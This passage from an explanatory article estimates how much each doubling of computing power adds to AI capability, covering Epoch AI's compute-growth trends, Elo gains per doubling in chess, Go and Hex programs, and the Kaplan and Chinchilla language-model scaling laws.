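# Extrapolating AI capability from computing power: what a doubling is worth on tests and benchmarks

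## What a doubling of computing power means

Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities in training, a long calculation in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Models trained with more compute generally do better on tests. Extrapolating capability from computing power means estimating how many points one more doubling of training compute adds on a test, a rating or an index.

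Forecasters want such a rate because they can count and project computing power, but not capability. The number of operations in a training run is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation to estimate what training runs cost. They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and assume that the early stages of training run at 15% to 35% of that peak and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those rates, 10^25 FLOP takes between 8 and 19 million chip-hours and costs between $12 million and $56 million. Nobody knows the inputs needed to calculate next year's test score in the same way, so forecasters project computing power and convert it into a score.

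The first of those steps has a fair record. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI started from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and assumed that training compute grew four to five times a year. That gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, the date of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This check makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the growth rate was estimated from data that included both models. A forecaster with only the models released before GPT-3 would have used rates between three and seven times a year, which give a range for GPT-4 spanning a factor of about ten. Epoch AI nevertheless called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and credited larger scale with about two-thirds of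 the improvement in language models over the preceding decade. The other third is one reason the second step, the conversion, is harder.

### Which computing power

"Computing power" can mean several quantities, and they do not move together.

Training compute in the strict sense covers only the final run that produces a released model. That run consists of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text in bulk, and post-training, in which developers train it further on chosen tasks and answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently received about 100 times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason at length before answering, which allowed them to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5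 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 for this reason, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. It is also unclear which compute to include. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, some of the large model's compute could reasonably count toward the small one's total, though the usual figures leave it out.

Inference compute is the computing a finished model uses to work on an answer. A user can double it for a single question by letting the model work longer, without retraining, so a gain per doubling of inference compute measures something different from a gain per doubling of training compute. Counting operations is a cruder measure for inference than for training, because memory and the links between chips also limit how fast a model can serve its users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run models on long tasks with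 tools grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Developers also spend heavily on experiments, trial runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. Final runs' share of computing operations probably differs from their share of spending, since chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

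A company's stock of chips is a poor proxy for the training compute of its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold, or about four doublings, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that OpenAI split it roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Yet by Epoch AI's count, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or fewer than 1.6 doublings. Dividing the same improvement in test scores by four doublings instead of 1.6 would give less than half as much improvement per doubling.

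Recent growth in training compute has come more from higher spending than from cheaper computing. Popular writing often credits AI progress to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but that affects how much computing a dollar buys, not how many dollars a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in the version of November 2026, puts the growth of AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years, and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2 times a year, close to the measured growth of training compute. Better chips therefore account for about 0.6 doublings a year and higher spending for about 1.8. The split is approximate because the periods behind the two rates do not match exactly, but spending accounts for most of the growth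 on any reading. Some of the extra money paid for longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year at the frontier since 2020. Since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, that source of growth may end around 2027.

### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning those near the top in training compute when they come out, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This is 2.3 doublings a year (2.0 to 2.6), or one every 5.2 months. A rough check on individual models gives a similar rate. The record rose from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is just under eleven doublings in a little over five years.

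The growth rate of training compute depends on which models are counted. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1 times a year for all notable models since 2010 and 5.3 times a year for the ten largest at any date, though growth in the latter group slowed to about 4.2 times after 2018. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, mostly because they began small and were catching up with the rest of the field. The models with the most compute are also not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly beat other companies' leading models. The figure of 5 times a year is therefore safe to use for growth in the largest training runs, but less so for growth in the compute behind the best test scores.

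### Equal ratios, equal gains

Most attempts to convert computing power into test scores assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling adds the same number of points regardless of the starting amount of computing power. The gain from an increase then depends only on how many doublings it contains. Purely for illustration, the last column below uses a gain of 3 points per doubling.

| Growth in compute | Doublings | Gain at 3 points per doubling |
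|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 times (about a year at the frontier) | 2.32 | 7.0 |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 10.0 |
| 100 times | 6.64 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 times | 13.29 | 39.9 |

A tenfold increase in computing power adds 3.32 times the gain from one doubling, so multiplying the gain per tenfold increase by 0.301 gives the gain per doubling. Each step requires more computing than the last. If the first tenfold increase takes 9 extra units of computing, the next takes 90 for the same 10-point gain.

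Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this relationship as capability = k·log F + b, where F is training compute, the logarithm is the natural one (to the base e, about 2.718), and b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Splitting b into a constant and a software term gives a general form:

S = a + k·ln(A·C)

Here S is the score and C the training compute. A is the software multiplier, the factor by which better algorithms and data stretch each operation compared with some reference recipe for which A = 1. The constant a sets the zero point, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Now double C and leave A alone:

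[a + k·ln(2·A·C)] − [a + k·ln(A·C)] = k·ln 2 ≈ 0.69·k

The result does not depend on A or C, so a single number can describe a doubling at any scale. A tenfold increase adds k·ln 10, or about 2.30·k.

The product A·C is called effective compute. Anson Ho explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Suppose an old recipe needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain capability, and a new recipe needs only 2 × 10^24. Then A = 5, and a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old recipe would need to match it. Forecasting models calculate effective compute in the same way. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 model multiplies spending by operations per dollar to get physical FLOP, then multiplies the result by algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP.

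Over any real year A and C both grow, and the score rises by k times the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. An analyst who divides that rise by the doublings of C alone mistakenly attributes software's contribution to hardware. If software improved exactly as fast as training compute grew (most estimates have it improving several-fold a year), the analyst's estimate of the gain per doubling would be twice the true k·ln 2. Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in size avoids this mistake, because A is then constant. Ho and colleagues estimate k this way, fitting a line within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models.

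The formula depends on two conditions that can fail. The first is that A is the same at every level of compute, so that better software shifts the line without changing its slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cited in the Epoch AI essay, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When the advantage grows with compute like this, k has changed, and some of what looks like software progress appears only because developers also scaled up. The second problem arises from distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If only the small run is counted, this looks like a thirtyfold gain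 in A, but the gain depends on the teacher already existing, and a developer cannot use it to push the largest models thirty times further.

### What kind of score can rise by equal steps

A straight line in ln C cannot describe a percentage of correct answers for long, because the line passes 100% and the percentage cannot. Percentages usually follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, steepest in the middle and flat again near 100%. Ho and colleagues use the form

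p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(S − D)))

where p is the share of answers a model gets right, S its capability, D the difficulty of the test, and α the sharpness with which the test separates weak models from strong ones. When S equals D, the model scores 50%. (On questions with four options, guessing alone yields 25%, and the curve has to start there instead of at zero.)

The odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), equal e^(α·(S − D)). A doubling of compute adds k·ln 2 to S, so it multiplies the odds by 2^(α·k). If α·k = 1, each doubling of compute doubles the odds, and a model that starts at 50% moves to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over four doublings. The first doubling adds 17 percentage points and the fourth about 5, although both add the same amount to S. A figure in percentage points per doubling therefore holds only for a stated part of the curve.

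Item response theory uses such curves to estimate people's ability from their test answers. It places every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty on the same scale, and the logistic curve turns the gap between them into the chance of a correct answer. Statisticians fit all the abilities and difficulties at once, so they can compare people who took different tests, as long as the tests have enough questions or test-takers in common. Ho and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI models, but use the average score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of test questions) instead of the result on each question.

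Such a fit does not determine the zero or unit of its scale. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does dividing them all by some number and multiplying every slope α by the same number. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The size of a point depends on the convention, so a gain of 5 points per doubling on one scale may be smaller than a gain of 0.1 points on another.

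A rate per doubling can use any unit, just as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But it requires an equal-interval scale, on which a step of a given size means the same amount everywhere. Some scales only rank. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first but not by how much. Suppose three models from one family, trained with 1, 2 and 4 units of compute, score 10, 20 and 30. A doubling appears to be worth 10 points. But if the scale only ranks, scores of 10, 20 and 100 would carry the same information, and the second doubling would be worth eight times the first.

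In item response theory, a one-unit rise in ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The units are equal in that sense, but they may not be equal amounts of capability in any wider sense, and researchers dispute whether capability has such a unit at all.

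## Chess and Go programs: rating points per doubling

Chess offers the longest record of computing power turned into skill. Programs have entered tournaments since 1967, the rules have stayed the same, and anyone can run one program on a slow machine and a fast one and count the wins. The unit of skill is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It depends on results alone. A player who leads an opponent by d points should score, on average,

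E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. This is the logistic curve of item response theory with an opponent in place of the question. A lead of 120 points corresponds to odds of two to one, wherever on the scale the two players stand. The zero point is again arbitrary, so only differences between ratings mean anything.

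In a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Edward Felten pointed to a chart of chess programs' ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose in close to a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity grew exponentially. Equal rating gains per doubling of computing would produce such a line. Felten used the chart to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. If returns to design work resemble those in chess, he argued, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. However, the chart does not show how many rating points each doubling was worth, because, as Felten noted, chess algorithms improved exponentially too. Measuring the hardware's contribution requires running the same program with different amounts of computing.

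### One program at different search budgets

A chess program searches through possible moves and replies and evaluates the positions it reaches. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example with ten possible moves at each turn, in which looking four half-moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000. In this example, each tenfold increase in computing adds one half-move, however deep the search already goes. This is a reason to expect a constant gain in strength per doubling. According to *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, experimenters have reported such a gain in the board game Hex but diminishing returns in Go. Real chess programs skip most branches. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, say that version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per turn in deep searches.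 At that rate, a doubling adds about 1.7 half-moves.

Computer-chess enthusiasts have long used a rule of thumb of about 70 rating points per doubling. JayRod lists estimates of 60, 72, 75 and 100 points in the TalkChess forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* An older test on the Stockfish developers' page *Useful data* fits the rule well. Stockfish performed 218 points better with about 480 seconds a game than with 60, or 73 points for each of the three doublings.

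In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested the rule over a much wider range. The program Houdini 3 played against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other. It played about 5,000 games at each of the lowest steps and about 1,000 at each of the highest. The last column below gives 400 × log10(wins/losses), which ignores draws.

| Positions per move | Draws | Rating gain | Gain without draws |
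|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 33% | 179 | 305 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 47% | 134 | 294 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| 8,192,000 to 16,384,000 | 67% | 68 | 234 |

The eleven doublings from 2,000 to 4,096,000 positions added 1,920 points, compared with the 770 they would have added at 70 points per doubling. The 70-point rule holds only at the largest search budgets, in the last two rows of the table. Laskos expected the gain to keep falling, from about 70 points when a program has 4 minutes for 40 moves to about 45 when it has two hours. Because the gain per doubling shrinks, the formula S = a + k·ln(A·C), which implies a constant gain, does not fit. Laskos instead fitted a gain of roughly 18,100/(ln N)² per doubling, where N is the smaller number of positions, which gives 313 points for the first doubling and 86 for the eleventh.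 Using a more exact curve, Laskos summed the gains over infinitely many doublings and estimated perfect play at about 4,870 points, about 1,700 above Houdini 3, though most of that sum comes from budgets nobody has tested.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, ran a similar experiment with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, halving the number of positions it searched per move twelve times. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions to 8.7 million, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, to about 4,300, lowered it by 335. The losses in between rise unevenly (35, then 108, then 67), and the 14-point figure comes from only 100 games, whereas Stockfish's developers say that measuring differences accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands. The gain also depends on the program. Going from roughly 2 to 4 million positions added 79 points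 for Houdini 3 but 28 for Stockfish 8. For Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480*, reported only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 positions.

Some of this flattening comes from the rating scale. Stronger programs draw more often, and draws pull the score towards 50% and shrink the rating gap. TalkChess members hgm and Adam Hair made this point in JayRod's thread. Laskos's results partly support them. From the first row of the table to the last, the gain falls by a factor of 4.5 with draws included and by 1.8 without them.

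The starting position matters for the same reason. To reduce draws, developers often begin test games from positions that favour one side. In the Stockfish developers' matches against Stockfish 17, doubling Stockfish 14's time from 240 to 480 seconds added 42 points from such openings and 12 from balanced ones. Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed. That may be nearly true from balanced positions, where Stockfish's developers report draw rates approaching 100% between top programs, which leaves little room for any improvement to show.

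### Old programs on new machines

Hippke also used these experiments to ask how much of the progress in computer chess came from hardware. Stockfish 8, slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer, would have played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost that year to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. Home computers running the software of their day did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have brought them there about a decade sooner.

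In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) gave Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, about 200 times the computing per move that it had on a 1994 Pentium processor. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel's was 2,689, up from 2,415 on the Pentium. Rebel therefore gained 274 points over 7.6 doublings, or only 36 per doubling. Hardware alone closed 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish 13 on the new one, or between 17% and 28% allowing for the stated error.

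Hippke attributed a larger share of the improvement to hardware, over a shorter period. Between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, good home processors became about eight times faster. That speed-up added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating, half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. It was only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, which was larger because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences. Laskos's Houdini matches may exaggerate gains in the same way. Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is right, because each further doubling adds fewer points, so hardware's share shrinks over longer periods.

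Much of this difference disappears if the contributions are counted in doublings of computing power. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, so software contributed the equivalent of five doublings in eight years. Hardware contributed three, or 38% of the total. Over the longer period from Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, software contributed 9.6 doublings, since Stockfish 13 could match Rebel 6 with about 1/800 of the computing power. Hardware contributed 7.6, or 44% of the total.

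Even this measure depends on the level of play. According to the Stockfish developers' figures, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in games of roughly 10 seconds a side, but about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds. The software multiplier A grows with computing power here, as it did in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, so no single value of A describes the improvement.

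### Decades of programs in one regression

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, based on games against people until 2006 and on the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They fitted a straight line relating rating to the logarithm of computing power, measured in positions searched per second. For Go, they used programs since 1990, inferred ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the handicaps given, and measured computing power in operations per second. They applied the same method to three practical fields.

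| Field | Observations | Change per tenfold | Change per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | +73 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | +74 Elo | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | −0.33 °F error | −0.10 °F error | 94% |
| Protein folding (score out of 100) | 5 | +6.7 points | +2.0 points | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling success | 33 | +43 percentage points | +13 percentage points | 85% |

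Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, including for weather forecasts up to seven days ahead, which the paper describes as the share of improvement explained. The chess rate is close to the old rule of thumb and to the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Over the whole period, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew 38% a year. Multiplying that growth by the fitted slope gives about 34 points a year, most of the gain.

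In Hippke's direct tests, however, hardware accounted for between 23% and 50% of the chess gains, far below 88%. The main reason for the gap is that programs with more computing power were usually also newer and better written, so the slope includes some of software's contribution. This is consistent with Thompson's account in MIT News' *Q&A* that users constantly redesign their algorithms to exploit extra computing power rather than simply running old programs on faster computers. Crediting those redesigns to computing is defensible when estimating what society would lose without faster machines, but it overstates what one more doubling would do for an existing program.

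Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more computing power causes better performance. Engineers in these fields run experiments before buying larger machines (weather forecasters, for example, check whether running a model for twice as long improves its forecasts), and organisations have paid for increasingly expensive computers because they expected better results. Both arguments support the claim that computing helps, but they don't establish how much. The argument from spending is also weaker for chess, where the cost of the machines has fallen since 1997.

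### Training compute in Hex

The chess figures measure inference compute, the computing a finished program uses during a game. The Go regression does not measure training compute because it uses operations per second, which leave out how long the neural networks behind AlphaGo and its successors trained. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied training compute directly.

Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and pairs of them played 1,024 games each. For each board size, he took the best rating reached at each level of training compute. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, these ratings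 are flat while the networks play no better than random, then rise in a nearly straight line, and flatten again at perfect play.

Along the straight part, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling. Jones summarises this by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, though a 150-point lead strictly corresponds to 70%. He notes that this resembles a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

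The slope was the same for all board sizes, but each step up in size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. Results on small boards predicted results on larger boards well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a later study by Neumann and Gros that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also found that, on the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute allowed a program to play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it hardly searched at all. One doubling of training therefore replaced about 1.2 doublings of search. This surprised Jones, who had expected extra compute to add much more strength during play than in training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

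### Why board games may mislead

The rules of chess and Go are fixed and fully known, so a program can calculate exactly what position follows from each move and use extra computing power to search further ahead. A system that writes a contract or plans an experiment can't calculate exactly what will happen next, so the same extra computing power may improve its results much less.

Training is also easier for board games, because every game has a definite result and a program can play itself to generate as many examples with correct outcomes as its computing power allows. In many other tasks, good examples are scarce and people disagree about which answer is best. For both reasons, board games probably overstate what a doubling achieves elsewhere. Jones warned that the smooth gains in Hex might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

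The ceiling in board games can bias the estimate the other way, because further computing adds almost nothing once programs approach perfect play, whereas many practical tasks have no known best possible performance. Elo also assumes that strength is consistent across opponents, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors and could fail partly among AI systems with different strengths. A single rating would then hide the skills at which the lower-rated system is better.

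## Scaling laws: what a doubling does to a language model's loss

Language models have no opponents to beat, so researchers track their training by the loss instead. In pre-training, a model reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs.

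### A power law in compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. The training text was WebText2, about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each. The researchers varied the number of parameters, the amount of text and the shape of the network, and measured the loss on text held back from training. With the number of parameters fixed, shape had only a slight effect on the loss, even when the ratio of the network's width to its depth changed 40-fold.

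"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) compared models of different sizes to find the lowest loss for each amount of training compute, C. These lowest losses followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with loss proportional to C^(−0.050). Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.050) = 0.966, a fall of 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 10.9%. Halving the loss would take 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute.

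The exponent of 0.050 is corrected for wasted compute. All the runs processed the same number of tokens between adjustments to the model's weights, which wastes some compute, and the raw results gave an exponent of 0.057, or a 3.9% drop in loss per doubling of compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed without that waste, and recommended using the corrected exponent for extrapolation. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel, so the trend was not limited to WebText2.

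Under a pure power law, loss would eventually approach zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their trends would have to level off, but saw no sign of this in their data.

### Dividing a doubling between size and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

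L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The reducible loss is L − E. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from more than 400 runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

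Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6·N·D for N parameters and D tokens. A developer can use a doubling of compute to train a model twice as large, train on twice as much text, or do some of each. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which means 66% more parameters and 21% more text per doubling. Hoffmann and colleagues found a nearly equal split, with about 41% more of each.

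They reached it in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size did best at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted the formula above and solved it for the best split. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the model smaller towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. They had also used much smaller models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, cite later work that attributes another part to how Kaplan and colleagues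 counted parameters. Their count left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers.

To test the equal split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large collection of texts.

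### The reducible loss removed by one doubling

The gain per doubling follows from the formula. For a fixed amount of compute, D = C/(6N), so the reducible loss depends only on N:

L − E = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term and increases the second, because it leaves less compute for text. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

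The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every level of compute, and a doubling has to shrink both by the same factor. Suppose the doubling multiplies N by 2^a and D by 2^b, with a + b = 1. The first term shrinks by 2^(−αa) and the second by 2^(−βb). These are equal when a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β), so the whole reducible loss changes by the factor

2^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62 = 0.154, so each doubling of compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 2^−0.154 = 0.899, a reduction of about 10% whatever the starting point. Each doubling therefore raises −ln(L − E) by the same amount, which is the pattern of logarithmic returns assumed in most conversions.

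The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the runs from the position and colour of points on a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as they later confirmed. The error was visible in the published results, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the other two methods, and had margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

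| | Published | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed per doubling | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Reducible loss removed per tenfold | 29.8% | 33.7% |

If both exponents were one standard error lower, a doubling would remove 11.0% of the reducible loss, and if both were one standard error higher, it would remove 12.2%. The correction thus raises the percentage a little, but it also raises the floor E, which leaves less reducible loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the reducible loss drops from 0.25 to 0.16, and the next doubling lowers the loss by 0.018 instead of 0.024.

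The 3.4% rate is a share of the total loss and the rate of about 11% is a share of the part above the floor, so the two don't conflict. The corrected constants allow a comparison, assuming the best split at each level of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.11 | 2.93 | 4.4% |
| 10^20 | 0.74 | 2.55 | 3.4% |
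| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 2.5% |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 | 1.2% |
| 10^25 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.6% |

The two laws roughly agree at 10^20 FLOP, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. The match is only rough because the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently. At higher compute, a law without a floor overstates the gain. The last two rows lie beyond the training runs used for the fit, and their figures depend heavily on E. At 10^25 FLOP, one standard error in E is about a third of the estimated reducible loss.

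### A fixed recipe

The constants describe one design of network trained on one kind of text. A better recipe that lowers A, B or E lowers the loss without changing the percentage removed per doubling. If the recipe changes α or β, that percentage changes, and the transformer's growing advantage over older networks suggests this can happen. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best split had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality.

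Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the parameter counts. They found three possible readings of the counts in the Chinchilla study, which differed by up to 15.2%, and all three gave nearly the same constants and about 20 tokens per parameter. But when they deliberately distorted the counts, adding or subtracting up to about 40 million parameters for every model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at its corrected value, the gain per doubling would then range from about 9% to 13% of the reducible loss. This distortion is extreme, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but it shows why a choice such as whether to count embeddings can alter an exponent.

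### Enough fresh text

If extra compute is split equally between model size and training text, the amount of text has to double with every fourfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, would need about 41 trillion tokens.

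If developers had run out of fresh text at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's data term, with the corrected constants, would stay at 0.075 however large the model became. All further doublings of computing power together could then remove at most 52% of the reducible loss. The first doubling would lower the loss by 0.017, almost as much as with unlimited text, but the fifth would lower it by only 0.007 instead of 0.011.

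Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated a similar slowdown. They calculated that once text was the constraint, loss would fall only as about C^(−0.03), or 2.1% per doubling instead of 3.4%. Because their split added so little text, they expected to reach that point at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The equal split raises that threshold, as long as developers can find the text.

Neither calculation shows how much repeated text helps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that made less than one full pass through the data, and it has no term for repetition. Developers do repeat some sources; Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times. The calculation for a fixed 1.4 trillion tokens assumes further passes add nothing, so it is too pessimistic if repetition helps at all.

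It may also be too optimistic, because the formula adds the effects of size and text separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 existing training runs and found that enlarging a model helps more when it also has more text. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. For any other k, the exponent for the best split of compute between parameters and data becomes k·αβ/(α+β). Doubling compute therefore still removes a constant share of the reducible loss, but that share has to be calculated from new constants.

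### The best split and overtraining

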